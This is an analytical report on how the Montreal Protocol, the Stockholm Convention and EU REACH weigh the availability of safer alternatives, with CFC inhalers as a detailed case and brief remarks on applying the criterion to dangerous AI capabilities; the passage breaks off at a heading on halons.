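# Availability of safer alternatives as a criterion in ozone and chemical controls, and its possible use for dangerous AI capabilities

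## Three control systems and where each asks about alternatives

When governments consider banning a dangerous substance, they often ask whether something safer could do the same job. In chemicals law, the availability of alternatives is a formal criterion. It can decide whether a use ends on a fixed date, continues for some years under an exemption, or never gets permission. An alternative can be another chemical or a different product, process or practice, as long as it can replace the controlled one and works acceptably well.

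Three systems have applied the criterion long enough to leave a detailed record. The Montreal Protocol is the worldwide treaty on substances that deplete the ozone layer. The Stockholm Convention, adopted in 2001, covers persistent organic pollutants, which are toxic chemicals that resist breakdown, build up in living things and travel far from where they were released. REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals) is the European Union's general law on industrial chemicals.

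The same question would arise if governments agreed to control dangerous AI capabilities, meaning things an AI system can do that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into defended networks unaided. How well the criterion would apply to AI depends on how it works for chemicals. The procedure matters a good deal there, because officials in the three systems consider alternatives at different stages and use the answer differently.

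### The Montreal Protocol

The Protocol controls substances by date. *Article 2A*, published by the Ozone Secretariat, covers chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans. It required each party (a state that has joined the treaty) first to hold its production and consumption at the 1986 level, then to cut both to a quarter of that level from 1994 and to zero from 1996. Producing countries could still make limited amounts for the basic domestic needs of developing countries, but that allowance shrank in steps from 2003 and reached zero in 2010.

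This timetable applies whether or not a particular user has found a replacement. Alternatives are considered under an exception to the 1996 ban, which lets the parties permit the production or consumption necessary for uses "agreed by them to be essential". That wording does not mention alternatives, but an older version of the rule on halons, gases for fighting fires, did. The text reprinted in the Marine Mammal Commission's compendium made an exception for "essential uses for which no adequate alternatives are available". The parties have since put the test in a separate decision, under which a use is essential only if society needs it and no acceptable, feasible alternative is available.

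The Ozone Secretariat's *The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel Primer* describes the yearly cycle for exemptions. A government that wants an exemption nominates the use and states an amount by 31 January. One of five technical options committees then checks the nomination against criteria the parties have adopted. Each committee has about twenty specialists in a field such as foams, refrigeration or fire suppression, and works under the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (the Panel), which reports to the parties. The Meeting of the Parties then decides whether to grant the exemption.

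Methyl bromide, a fumigant, has its own category, "critical use", which depends on the user's circumstances. Governments submit nominations by 24 January, and the responsible committee normally publishes initial recommendations in May. The parties' working group discusses them in June or July. After hearing again from the nominating governments, the committee issues final recommendations in time for the parties' year-end meeting. Because this process takes nearly a year, the parties have set up a separate procedure for emergencies.

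The Panel has 18 to 22 members. The parties appoint them for up to four years at a time, but they serve as individual experts and may not take instructions from governments or industry. Under its terms of reference, the Panel "does not evaluate policy issues and does not recommend policy". In practice the separation from policy is less clear, because experts who recommend for or against a nomination have to judge what is feasible and for whom. However, only the parties can grant the exemption.

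The parties also do not reconsider every use each year. In the 1990s they gave laboratory and analytical uses a general exemption, initially for two years. They kept extending it, and in 2019 they made it indefinite but reserved the right to review it.

Alternatives also affect the timetable. The parties must reassess their control measures at least every four years using scientific, environmental, technical and economic information, and the Panel supplies the information about substitutes. The newest schedule, under the Kigali Amendment, phases down hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerants that warm the climate. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), a briefing note for the amendment's tenth anniversary, reports that almost all parties have met their initial targets under it.

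### The Stockholm Convention

Under the Stockholm Convention, any party may start the process by proposing a single chemical for listing, meaning addition to the annexes of substances that the treaty controls. Article 8 sets out the steps that follow (Secretariat of the Stockholm Convention, *Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants (POPs)*, 2020).

The Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee (the Review Committee) begins by screening the proposal against Annex D, whose criteria concern chemistry and biology:

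- **Persistence:** the chemical's half-life, the time in which half of it breaks down, is more than two months in water or more than six months in soil or sediment.
- **Bioaccumulation:** its concentration in aquatic species reaches more than 5,000 times that in the water, or other data point the same way.
- **Long-range transport:** measurements or models show that it can reach places distant from its source. If it moves mainly through the air, its half-life there should exceed two days.
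- **Adverse effects:** there is evidence of harm to health or the environment, or toxicity data that indicate a potential for it.

Article 8 requires the Review Committee to apply the criteria flexibly, and Annex D allows other evidence of persistence and bioaccumulation when a chemical does not meet the numerical thresholds.

If the proposal passes, the Review Committee prepares a risk profile under Annex E. It gathers data on the chemical's production, uses, releases, environmental fate and exposure, and judges whether its long-distance transport is likely to cause significant harm "such that global action is warranted". A proposal can proceed at this stage without full scientific certainty. The committee sets aside proposals that fail at either stage, but a party can ask it to reconsider and, if the proposal is set aside again, take the matter to the Conference of the Parties, the treaty's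 governing body.

The risk management evaluation, under Annex F, is the first stage that calls for the Review Committee to consider what could replace the chemical. That annex, the Stockholm Convention's *Information on Socio-Economic Considerations*, has six headings for alternatives: technical feasibility, costs (including environmental and health costs), efficacy, risk, availability and accessibility. The list is indicative and also covers other matters, including waste disposal, countries' capacity for monitoring, and the effects of a control on health, farming and the economy. Annex F contains no formula for weighing these matters against each other.

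The Review Committee then makes its recommendation, and the Conference of the Parties decides "in a precautionary manner" whether to list the chemical and with what controls. Annex A covers chemicals to be eliminated, Annex B covers chemicals to be restricted, and Annex C covers unintentional releases. The listing binds the parties one year after the treaty's depositary notifies them, except those that formally decline it or have reserved the right to accept each amendment separately.

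Listings in Annexes A and B can include exemptions for named uses. A country that needs a "specific exemption" enters its name in a public register, and the entry normally lapses five years after the controls on that chemical take effect. The Conference may extend it by up to five years. Once no country is registered for an exemption, no country can register for it again. Annex B also allows "acceptable purposes", which continue under periodic review. For the insecticide DDT, the Conference must evaluate the continued need at least every three years, in consultation with the World Health Organization. This evaluation includes the availability and suitability of alternatives.

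### REACH

REACH (*Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2006) places duties directly on companies. For most industrial chemicals, the main duty is registration. A company may in principle sell a registered substance without prior approval, as the European Law Blog's *Same Substance, Different Rules* explains. Only the "substances of very high concern" listed in Annex XIV require authorisation.

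A substance qualifies for Annex XIV by its properties. Article 57 covers substances in the higher categories for causing cancer, genetic mutations or reproductive harm, those that persist and accumulate in living things, and, case by case, others of equivalent concern, such as some that disrupt hormones. A member state, or the European Chemicals Agency at the European Commission's request, prepares a dossier on the substance. If other authorities comment on the dossier, a committee of member states must agree unanimously that the substance qualifies. If it does not, the Commission proposes a decision. Substances that qualify join a candidate list, from which the agency recommends priorities for the annex. It normally favours substances that persist and accumulate, are in wide dispersive use or are used in high volumes.

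Each entry in Annex XIV has a sunset date. After that date, no company may sell or use the substance without an authorisation, unless the entry exempts the use. Applications are due at least 18 months before the sunset date, and a company that applies in time may keep selling or using the substance until its application is decided.

The application must include an analysis of alternatives, covering their risks and the technical and economic feasibility of switching to them. If the analysis shows a suitable alternative is available, the applicant must add a substitution plan that commits to switching by a stated timetable. Two of the agency's committees then have ten months to draft opinions. The Committee for Risk Assessment examines the risks from the use and the measures to contain them. The Committee for Socio-economic Analysis examines the economic and social factors and the alternatives.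 Both committees must take into account outside submissions about alternative substances or techniques.

After receiving the final opinions, the Commission has three months to draft a decision, on which the member states vote. Applications can take much longer than these periods. In the application that led to *Commission v Sweden* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2021), the company applied in November 2013 and the Commission decided in September 2016, more than a year after the sunset date.

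How much turns on alternatives depends on the legal ground. Under Article 60(2) the Commission must grant the authorisation if the applicant shows adequate control of the risk, and the existence of a safer alternative is no bar. That ground is closed to substances that persist and accumulate, and to carcinogens and others for which assessors cannot determine a safe threshold. For these, and wherever control of the risk falls short, Article 60(4) applies. The Commission may then grant an authorisation only if the socio-economic benefits outweigh the risk and there are no suitable alternatives. Both conditions must hold, so an applicant who has nothing to change to can still lose because the risk is too great for the benefit. (What makes an alternative "suitable", and who must prove that none exists, has been a matter for the EU courts.)

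Every authorisation has a review period. The Commission may also reopen one at any time if new information on substitutes appears, and may amend or withdraw it if a suitable alternative has become available. This procedure seems likely to stay the same for some time. On 27 April 2026 the Commission told members of the European Parliament that it would not propose its long-planned revision of REACH, and changes to authorisation now "appear off the table", according to the National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026).

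A restriction, by contrast, needs no applicant. After the same two committees give their opinions and the member states vote, the Commission adds a ban or limit to Annex XVII that applies to everyone, with derogations (the EU's word for exemptions) for named uses. The proposal on PFAS, a large family of fluorinated chemicals, is about to pass from the committees to the Commission. The socio-economic committee adopted its final opinion on 19 November 2026 and supported a group ban with derogations for particular uses, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig reports in *EU-Wide PFAS Restrictions Move Forward Under REACH* (2026).

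### Finding a hazard and choosing a control

| System | How authorities establish the danger | What the answer about alternatives decides | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | The parties bring the substance under control because it depletes ozone | Whether a use gets an exemption after the phase-out date | Meeting of the Parties |
| Stockholm Convention | Screening (Annex D) and risk profile (Annex E) | Which control measure and exemptions the Review Committee recommends | Conference of the Parties |
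| REACH authorisation | Hazardous properties (Article 57) | Whether the Commission may grant an authorisation at all, unless the applicant shows adequate control of the risk | European Commission |

Identifying a hazard and choosing a control require different evidence. A substance's hazard depends on how long it lasts, where it travels, and what it does to living tissue or to ozone, whether or not anyone has a use for it. The choice of a control depends on what people could do instead, so it can change when a new product reaches the market or a price falls.

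The lack of an alternative does not make a substance less hazardous under any of the three systems. A party with an exemption under the Stockholm Convention must still ensure that production and use prevent or minimise human exposure and releases to the environment. The holder of a REACH authorisation must still reduce exposure as far as is technically and practically possible, whatever other conditions the Commission has set. A good substitute does not make a harmless chemical a candidate for control either, because a proposal that fails the Stockholm Convention's Annex D screening never reaches the evaluation of alternatives.

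Governments consider the risk profile and the risk management evaluation together when they make the final decision at the Conference of the Parties. A shortage of alternatives could incline them to restrict the chemical instead of eliminating it, or in principle not to list it at all. Even then, the risk profile would stand as their own committee's account of the danger they had chosen to accept.

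A treaty that listed dangerous AI capabilities would need the same two kinds of judgment. Its parties might establish the danger by testing what a system can do, but to decide on an exemption they would have to compare the capability with something else that serves the same purpose. That alternative could be a narrower or safer model, a method that uses no AI, or the same model made available to fewer people.

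## What counts as an alternative

Annex F of the Stockholm Convention lists headings for comparing alternatives but does not define the term. The Convention's Review Committee defined it in *General guidance on considerations related to alternatives and substitutes* (2009) as a chemical, material, product, product design, system, production process or strategy that can replace the controlled chemical "while maintaining an acceptable level of efficacy". An alternative can also replace the materials, products or systems that rely on the chemical. A manufacturer can therefore use another ingredient, redesign the product so that it needs no such ingredient, or replace the product with something else that serves the customer acceptably well.

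The committee expressly counts measures that use no chemicals as alternatives. Its example from farming is integrated pest management, which replaces pesticides with physical, mechanical and biological methods. The guidance is only advisory. It does not override national rules or determine whether any particular substance has a feasible alternative.

### Efficacy, feasibility, availability and accessibility

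"There is no alternative" can mean that nothing else works, that nothing else is on sale, or that a particular buyer cannot get the alternative. The committee defined four properties to distinguish such claims. The *Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (2026), the Panel's yearly survey of substitutes under the Montreal Protocol, includes products that have only some of these properties.

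Efficacy is how well an alternative performs, including its limitations. Makers of polyurethane foam can expand it with water instead of a fluorinated gas. The water reacts with the other ingredients and releases carbon dioxide, which forms the bubbles. Water is cheap, and some manufacturers already use it for commercial refrigeration equipment that does not have to meet strict energy rules. But the resulting foam insulates less well, and makers of household refrigerators generally avoid it because they could not meet their efficiency requirements with it.

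An alternative is technically feasible if it can in practice be applied to the use in question. Hydrocarbons such as pentane also expand foam, and refrigerator makers in developing countries have largely converted to them. They are on sale and insulate well enough, but they are flammable. Contractors who spray insulation do not widely use them at flammable concentrations, presumably because vapour and sparks are harder to keep apart on a building site than in a factory. Factories also need time to prepare for flammable agents, which the Panel estimates at 18 to 36 months for makers of extruded polystyrene foam.

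Availability is the extent to which an alternative is on the market or ready for immediate use. Aircraft cargo compartments, for example, still depend on halon 1301, a fire-extinguishing gas that depletes ozone. A blend of carbon dioxide and a chemical called 2-BTP is a possible replacement. But no aircraft manufacturer has approved the blend, and no civil aviation authority has approved it for cargo compartments, so airlines cannot install it now.

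Accessibility is how easily people can obtain and use an alternative, given geographic, legal and other limits. Some fire-suppression systems release inert gas from cylinders. At 300 bar they need about half as many cylinders as at 150 bar, which saves space. The 300-bar equipment is on the market and works, but suppliers in Egypt can generally refill cylinders only to 150 bar. An Egyptian building owner who bought a 300-bar system might be unable to recharge it locally after a fire.

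The four properties are partly linked. The Stockholm Convention's guidance calls commercial availability "an important indicator of technical feasibility", since a method that some companies use will probably work for others. It also gives reasons why the method might not work for them, including patents, trade secrets and companies not knowing about it.

The definitions also differ in the period they cover. Technical feasibility extends to technology that experts expect in the foreseeable future, whereas availability concerns the present. A government can therefore report that an alternative is technically feasible but unavailable. An exemption with an end date suits that situation better than a permanent one.

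### Why the function comes first

The guidance sets out five steps. Authorities begin by collecting information on how people use the chemical, what it does for them and how much of it escapes into the environment. They then list candidate alternatives and check them for the four properties, assess the candidates' risks, assess the costs and benefits, and evaluate the results together. (How to screen alternatives for hazard is a subject of its own.)

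It matters a great deal whom the authorities consult. Manufacturers and importers know where the chemical goes, but the committee regards the end-users of products, such as farmers, hospitals and retailers, as best placed to choose products made without it. The committee recommends that cost assessments include redesign, waste handling and enforcement as well as the price of the alternative. It also notes that costs are likely to fall as more companies adopt an alternative, so an estimate made before a ban may be too high. For the final evaluation, it provides a table for comparing all candidates on the same points: whether they can perform the same functions, what changes in equipment and training they require, whether there is enough of them, how quickly companies could switch, and how uncertain the answers are.

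Information about uses is organised by "use category", which groups uses with similar functions and applications. The committee's example is pentaBDE (pentabromodiphenyl ether), a flame retardant that manufacturers put in the polyurethane foam of chairs, sofas and mattresses. Because it did the same job in each product, these uses belong to one category, "flame-retardant polyurethane foam". One search for alternatives can then cover every product in the category. The category also helps to define an exemption, because the parties need a description of a use before they can exempt it.

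A chemical's name is a poor starting point for finding alternatives because one chemical can have several unrelated uses. Tickner, Schifano and colleagues, in *Advancing Safer Alternatives Through Functional Substitution* (2015), give the example of formaldehyde, which thickens nail polish, glues building products together and keeps tissue samples from decaying in medical laboratories. No single substitute is likely to replace it in all three uses.

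Starting from the name of the chemical to be replaced also tends to lead to a near copy. Shop receipts and similar thermal papers use bisphenol A to pass protons to a dye, which then shows colour. A chemist who only has to avoid bisphenol A will probably pick a molecule of similar structure, such as bisphenol S, which may mimic the hormone oestrogen about as strongly. If the chemist instead starts from the function, supplying protons to the dye, the search can extend to molecules that are unlikely to mimic oestrogen.

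Even a use category can narrow the search for alternatives too early. "Flame-retardant polyurethane foam" names a material and one of its properties, so it leaves out a cushion made of something else. The committee partly corrects for this by advising governments that want an exemption to describe alternative processes, products, materials and systems, and to explain how their use differs from similar uses that already have alternatives.

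### Furniture foam at three levels

Tickner and colleagues describe a chemical's function at three levels: what it does as a chemical, what it does in a particular product, and the broader service that someone wants from the product. They admit that the boundaries are not always clear. In practice, the levels roughly correspond to replacing the chemical, replacing the material or process, and removing the need. Describing the function more broadly adds candidates to the list of alternatives.

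*Replacing the chemical.* According to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), American manufacturers added pentaBDE to furniture foam to meet flammability requirements until the industry voluntarily stopped producing the chemical at the end of 2004. EPA worked with chemical companies, furniture makers and others to compare replacements. *Environmental Profiles of Chemical Flame-Retardant Alternatives for Low-Density Polyurethane Foam* (EPA, 2005) evaluated 14 chemical formulations that might work in large-scale production. The list consisted of flame retardants, which is unsurprising because the leading American manufacturers of flame retardants had proposed all 14.

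*Replacing the material.* A sofa maker could instead put a fire-resistant barrier fabric between the cover and the foam, or use a filling that resists fire without additives. The foam's own flammability then matters less, and textile companies as well as chemical companies can offer solutions. EPA provided some information on barrier fabrics but did not discuss them extensively. The Stockholm Convention's later paper on decaBDE, a related flame retardant, gives such options more space, with separate sections for "Resin/Material substitution" and "Chemical Alternatives".

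*Removing the need.* In a fact sheet on the same project, EPA described the aim as finding "environmentally preferable ways to achieve fire safety", which covers much more than foam. Tickner and colleagues mention wider use of smoke detectors and report a debate over whether baby products and toys need flame retardants at all. If some do not, the alternative is to change the flammability standard. Whether society needs a function is also part of the essential-use test, and *Combined Application of the Essential-Use and Functional Substitution Concepts* (Roy, Cousins and colleagues, 2022) brings that test together with functional substitution.

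Some evidence suggests that standards matter as much as chemistry here. The Review Committee's guidance reproduces ten case studies of substitution that Lohse and colleagues conducted for the European Commission in 2003, with grades for the factors that helped or hindered each one. For flame retardants, cost and technical standards were both graded as strong hindrances, while the performance of the alternatives was graded neutral. These are analysts' judgements about a single case, but they suggest that looking only for better chemicals would have missed one of the main obstacles.

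The longer list also involves different decision-makers. A furniture company can buy another formulation or a barrier fabric, but only a regulator can rewrite the flammability standard. Tickner and colleagues describe the same difficulty with food cans. A can maker that wants to stop using bisphenol A can choose from only a few other linings, but the food company that buys the cans could switch to different packaging. Whether an alternative exists may therefore depend on whether the authority asks the can maker or the food company.

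### Does a broader search lead to safer choices?

Tickner and colleagues call their approach "functional substitution." They argue that comparing many ways to perform a function reduces the chance of regrettable substitution, in which the replacement proves dangerous too. *From incremental to fundamental substitution in chemical alternatives assessment* (2015) also recommends "function-based" substitution over piecemeal replacement.

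Their best example is metal degreasing. When regulations restricted some chlorinated solvents because of their toxicity, many small and medium-sized companies switched to other solvents that worked as well and cost about the same, but many of these were similarly toxic. The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Institute started from the task of getting grease off metal parts. It identified ultrasonic cleaning, water-based cleaning and metal-cutting methods that make degreasing unnecessary. In a larger project requested by the state legislature in 2005, the institute examined 16 uses of five chemicals and found many promising alternatives.

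These cases show that a broader search finds more candidates, but they are weaker evidence that it reduces harm. The paper does not compare later injuries, exposures or pollution at companies that searched broadly with those at companies that did not. Its examples also come from programmes that favoured the approach.

A longer list is also harder to judge. Two solvents differ mainly in their toxicity and in how workers are exposed to them, so an assessor can compare them directly. A new cutting method may instead expose workers to physical hazards or use more energy. *Alternatives assessment frameworks* (Jacobs, Malloy and colleagues, 2016), a review Tickner also worked on, found that the published methods for such comparisons agreed on the general steps but had gaps in characterising exposure, assessing effects over a product's life cycle and analysing the final decision. An assessor needs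 all three to compare a solvent with a cutting machine.

Functional substitution is therefore best supported as advice on which alternatives to list. Defining function broadly can keep good options from being overlooked, but it is not enough to identify the best one. Tickner and colleagues acknowledged that, as of 2015, no chemicals policy had adopted the approach systematically. The Review Committee's written guidance was already close to it, however.

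### How far redefinition can go

Defining the function more broadly sometimes reveals a workable alternative. Exporters in New Zealand used to fumigate logs with methyl bromide to keep beetles from reaching China. For many shipments, they now strip the bark from logs that travel on deck and treat those in the hold with phosphine, another fumigant, during the voyage. The Panel estimates that the phosphine treatment alone replaces about 2,000 tonnes of methyl bromide a year. Someone looking for a single replacement gas might have missed this combination, because stripping bark is not fumigation.

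Cooling has been harder to change. Almost all air conditioners use vapour compression, in which a refrigerant evaporates indoors and absorbs heat, then a compressor raises its pressure so that it can condense and release the heat outside. Many of these refrigerants are hydrofluorocarbons, which the Kigali Amendment phases down. If the function is defined as keeping a building comfortable, a machine that doesn't use vapour compression could count as an alternative, and engineers have worked on several.

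According to the Panel's May 2026 report, most of them still cannot replace vapour compression. Researchers continue to study solid-state devices, which use materials that warm and cool as a field or pressure changes. But the materials suffer fatigue and lose energy in each cycle, and the devices need strong fields or high pressures and are difficult to manufacture. The report is not entirely consistent about absorption and adsorption systems, which run on heat instead of a mechanical compressor. Its summary excludes them from the negative finding, but the detailed chapter concludes that none of the technologies it assessed can replace vapour compression for comfort cooling or heating.

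Insulation, shading and similar building measures can also cut the demand for cooling by about 30%, and the Panel calls them the most critical first step. They reduce how much refrigerant a country needs, but most buildings would still need some cooling. The practical alternatives for that cooling are still mostly other refrigerants in the same kind of machine. Many small portable air conditioners, for example, have switched to propane.

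The cooling case bears on an objection to this approach, which is that almost anything is replaceable if its function is described broadly enough. If pentaBDE's function was "fire safety", a smoke detector counts as an alternative, even though it only warns people of a fire. PentaBDE delayed ignition, and EPA credited it with saving lives. By the same reasoning, an electric fan could replace an air conditioner, and a government could describe a product's function broadly and then declare that banning it would cause no hardship.

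Under the Review Committee's definition, an alternative must maintain an "acceptable" level of efficacy. A fan that leaves a hospital ward dangerously hot is therefore not an alternative to an air conditioner, even if the two nominally serve the same function. This condition works well where someone has already set the acceptable level. Energy rules for refrigerators set it for insulating foam, so water-blown foam does not qualify there but can qualify in products with looser requirements.

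Where nobody has fixed the level, the reply is weaker. The guidance does not say how much loss of performance is acceptable or who decides. Efficacy also depends on the function chosen: a smoke detector is useless for delaying ignition but may do a good deal to prevent deaths. An existing standard is not always a sound guide either, since it may reflect what the old chemical could do more than what users need. (How much loss of performance an applicant must accept under EU law is a question for the courts.)

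An overly narrow description causes the opposite problem. A company that wants to keep a chemical can describe its function in such detail that only that chemical fits, and a developer describing the purpose of a dangerous AI capability would have the same incentive. A more useful description states the result the user needs and how good it must be, such as how long a cushion must resist a flame, without saying how to achieve it.

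## Essential uses and the test of having no alternative

Under the Montreal Protocol, governments had to agree on what counts as an acceptable alternative, and who decides, before the bans on halons and CFCs took effect in the mid-1990s. In 1992 they adopted *Decision IV/25*, which lets a party produce or import a banned substance for an essential use on four conditions:

1. The use is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, "encompassing cultural and intellectual aspects".
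2. There is no available alternative that is technically and economically feasible and acceptable for the environment and health.
3. Users have taken all economically feasible steps to minimise the use and its emissions.
4. Existing stocks, whether banked or recycled, cannot supply enough of the substance at the quality needed.

Conditions 1 and 2 determine whether a use is essential, and conditions 3 and 4 determine whether anyone may make or import more of the substance for it. The Protocol bans production and imports but not use, so an army with halon in storage can keep using it without an exemption. An exemption is permission to make or import a stated quantity in a stated year, and even an essential use does not qualify for one while existing stocks can supply it.

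A use must meet both of the first two conditions because either alone would exempt too much. People with asthma will always need medicine, so CFC inhalers could have kept their exemption indefinitely if need were enough. Without the requirement of need, trivial uses would qualify whenever nothing else gave quite the same result.

The European Commission's *Guiding criteria and principles for the essential use concept* (2024), which adapts the test for EU law, gives the example of a substance used in aircraft carpet only for decoration. This use fails the test because it isn't needed, even if no other substance produces the same finish. A CFC spray that delivers sterile talc into a patient's chest treats illness, but it fails because doctors can give the same talc suspended in liquid, according to the *2010 Report of the Medical Technical Options Committee*, by the Panel's specialists on inhalers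 and other medical products. American regulations still listed the spray as essential in 2010, although the United States had never nominated it under the Protocol.

The Commission points out that neither the Protocol nor any guidance defines the criteria further. In practice, the criteria have taken their meaning from the nominations governments made and the Panel's advice on them.

### How the Panel judges a nomination

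A company seeking an exemption must apply through its own government, which decides whether to nominate the use. The Panel's *Handbook on Essential Use Nominations* (2009) lists what the government must submit, including the quantity, the reasons the use is necessary, the alternatives investigated and why they were inadequate. The government must also describe efforts to limit emissions and to find stockpiled or recycled material. If a regulation requires the controlled substance, the government must explain what work is under way to change that regulation.

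The Panel's *Progress Report* of May 2004 describes how the technical options committee responsible for inhalers reviewed nominations. Three committee members assessed each nomination independently, and the committee could seek more expertise if those members disagreed. The full committee then agreed on a report by consensus. The Panel reviewed the result and either recommended the exemption or declared itself "unable to recommend" it.

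That wording puts the burden of proof on the nominating government, because the Panel can decline without proving that an alternative exists. In 2004 it was unable to recommend 4.2 tonnes of CFCs a year for a Polish inhaler because the data were incomplete. The committee supported Russia's request for 286 tonnes for 2006, but the Panel did not, because the nomination arrived seven weeks late.

By 2009 the Panel had recommended exemptions for only four kinds of use: inhalers, the manufacture of certain rocket motors, laboratory work, and firefighting with one type of halon in Russia. It had declined to recommend others, including servicing refrigeration equipment. The parties make the final decision and can attach conditions. They normally review the quantities every year and check every two years whether the use is still essential.

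Experts on a product often work for companies that make it. In 2010 the medical committee included the chief operating officer of Bangladesh's largest inhaler manufacturer and a consultant to an Italian manufacturer with business in Egypt, Iran and Syria. The committee disclosed these ties in its report and said that both men abstained on nominations in which the companies had an interest. Two other members abstained on nominations from five Asian countries after helping governments in the region prepare their applications. Some companies also paid for their employees or consultants to attend meetings.

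In 2012 the parties adopted more detailed rules in Decision XXIV/8, which the Ozone Secretariat's primer reproduces. Members must disclose potential conflicts of interest every year and report any material change within 30 days. A conflict is a current interest that a reasonable person would think significantly impairs the member's objectivity or gives someone an unfair advantage. Strong opinions and past interests do not count. Members may withhold commercially confidential information, but they must then stay out of all discussions and decisions on the subject.

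A member with a conflict of interest may lose the right to vote, and may also lose the right to take part in the discussion. The Panel can exclude one of its members from a topic against their will only by a three-quarters majority of the other members. A committee's co-chairs can exclude one of its members, who may appeal to the Panel. An excluded member may still answer colleagues' questions. Reports must reflect minority views, but outsiders cannot observe the meetings.

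These rules deal with a person's stake in a particular decision. They do less to address the committees' dependence on companies for information about factory capacity, costs and product development. That dependence mattered for inhalers because many of the companies that wanted CFCs were also developing the alternatives.

### CFC inhalers

A metered-dose inhaler is a small pressurised can that releases a measured puff of medicine for asthma or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lasting narrowing of the airways. These inhalers once used CFCs to propel the medicine. The Asian and Pacific Centre for Transfer of Technology (APCTT, 2016) explains that the parties allowed a temporary exemption in 1996 because CFC-free replacements were not available for the hundreds of millions of patients who relied on inhalers. An inhaler that used a hydrofluorocarbon (HFC) instead had gone on sale in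 Britain in 1994, but it delivered only salbutamol, a drug that quickly opens the airways, so it could not replace the whole range of CFC inhalers.

The table combines figures from the European Commission's *Strategy for the phaseout of CFCs in metered dose inhalers* (1998), the medical committee's 2010 report and the parties' *Decision XXVI/2*.

| Year | CFCs for inhalers, in tonnes | What the figure covers | Source |
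|---|---|---|---|
| About 1998 | 10,000 | Yearly use worldwide, for some 500 million inhalers | European Commission |
| 2009 | 2,300 | Estimated use worldwide | Medical committee |
| 2010 | 2,000 | Projected use worldwide | Medical committee |
| 2011 | 1,165 | Expected use, based mainly on exempted amounts | Medical committee |
| 2015 | 183 | Amount authorised for China, the only country still exempted | Decision XXVI/2 |

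A country's exemption often served patients elsewhere. In 1996 the European Commission approved 2,171 tonnes of CFCs for British manufacturers, but only about 40% of the inhalers were for use in Britain, a minister told Parliament in a written answer (Hansard, 1997). The parties later asked nominating governments to identify the markets they were supplying. In its 2004 nomination, the European Community could not say where 14% of its CFCs would end up.

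#### When there were enough alternatives

By 2004 satisfactory HFC inhalers were available worldwide, particularly for salbutamol. Two had been on the American market for more than two years, and the committee saw no technical barrier to ending CFC use in salbutamol inhalers in the United States. It still recommended the full American request of 1,900 tonnes for 2006, about 70% of it for salbutamol. Factories could not yet make enough HFC inhalers for every patient, and one company said it needed 12 to 18 months to expand. Before building the extra capacity, companies also wanted notice that sales of CFC inhalers would stop. The *Progress Report* suggested reviewing the 2006 quantity a year later.

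The committee treated an alternative as available only when there was enough of it. This protected patients but created a circular problem, because companies would not build capacity until governments set an end date, and governments hesitated to set one without that capacity. The United States did not remove the essential status of salbutamol inhalers until the end of 2008, more than four years after the committee had found no technical barrier.

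The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judged the other medicines one by one. In an earlier proposal, it said it would keep an active ingredient's essential status until at least one CFC-free product contained the same ingredient. From 2005 it could also withdraw the status if there were adequate alternatives, even if they contained a different medicine. This defined the inhaler's function more broadly. In *Use of Ozone-Depleting Substances; Removal of Essential-Use Designation (Flunisolide, etc.)* (2010), FDA withdrew the status of seven more medicines or combinations. The first withdrawals took effect after 60 days and the last at the end of 2013.

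In 2010, the medical committee concluded that HFC inhalers and dry powder inhalers, which need no propellant, covered all the key classes of drugs for the two diseases. It also considered that CFC inhalers for salbutamol and beclomethasone, an anti-inflammatory drug, were non-essential in most importing countries. By its rough estimates, HFC inhalers had a tenth of the climate impact of CFC inhalers, and dry powder inhalers had a hundredth.

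#### Patients and prices

To replace the propellant, manufacturers had to redesign cans, valves and seals, and a new formulation could deposit the drug differently in the lungs. The Commission's 1998 strategy warned that some patients' disease might be less well controlled for a short time after they switched, and called for intensive monitoring once the new products were on sale. The medical committee later added that no single type of inhaler suits every patient. These were reasons to want several alternatives before ending the exemption, even where one worked well for most people.

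Whether HFC inhalers cost more than CFC inhalers depends on which products are compared. In 2004 the Panel reported that imported HFC inhalers generally cost the same as the imported CFC inhalers they replaced. In 2010 the medical committee reported that in developing countries that made their own CFC inhalers, imported HFC inhalers from multinational companies could cost more than the local products, and poor patients could not afford them. Cheaper HFC inhalers from local manufacturers were reducing the gap.

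In Russia, some imported inhalers were competitively priced per dose, but Russian-made CFC inhalers cost the least per unit, and the committee feared that many patients could not pay more for each inhaler. The economic feasibility of the alternative therefore depended not only on the price per dose but also on how much a patient could spend at once. Russian manufacturers also needed money to convert their factories, which delayed the switch from CFCs.

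#### Ending the exemption

The parties pushed for alternatives by requiring companies that sought CFCs to show that they were working on CFC-free products and seeking approval for them. They also stopped new CFC inhalers from automatically counting as essential, and refused further CFCs to governments that had no plan to end their use in salbutamol inhalers. But enforcement was uneven. In 2004 some companies had no intention of reformulating their products, and the committee assumed that this was "not an absolute prohibition" to recommending CFCs for them.

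Stocks were another weak point. The United States held 1,828 tonnes at the end of 2003, and the committee calculated that approving its 2006 request would leave about three years' supply available in 2005. That is hard to reconcile with the rule that existing stocks be used first. Later in 2004, the parties asked governments to aim for no more than one year's supply when preparing nominations. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2005) allocated 1,820 tonnes to American users for 2005. American consumption fell from a peak of 2,645 tonnes in 1999 to 339 in 2009.

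Forecasts of need also proved too high. In its *Final report on decision XX/4* (2009), the Panel considered ways to supply a final 6,000 tonnes or so of CFCs for use from 2010 until the end of the phase-out, including a single last production run. A year later, the medical committee's country estimates for about the same period totalled roughly 4,600 tonnes. The committee concluded that existing stocks might be enough for most countries, with only China needing to produce more, for itself and Russia. Making too much would have left governments with surplus CFCs to destroy at considerable cost.

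For 2014 the parties authorised 235 tonnes of CFCs for inhalers in China and 212 tonnes in Russia. China's 183 tonnes for 2015 appears to have been the last inhaler exemption, and APCTT expected the remaining CFC inhalers to disappear during 2016. The exemption lasted about twenty years. It began in 1996 for developed countries and was extended to developing countries when their ban took effect in 2010.

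### Halons and rocket motors

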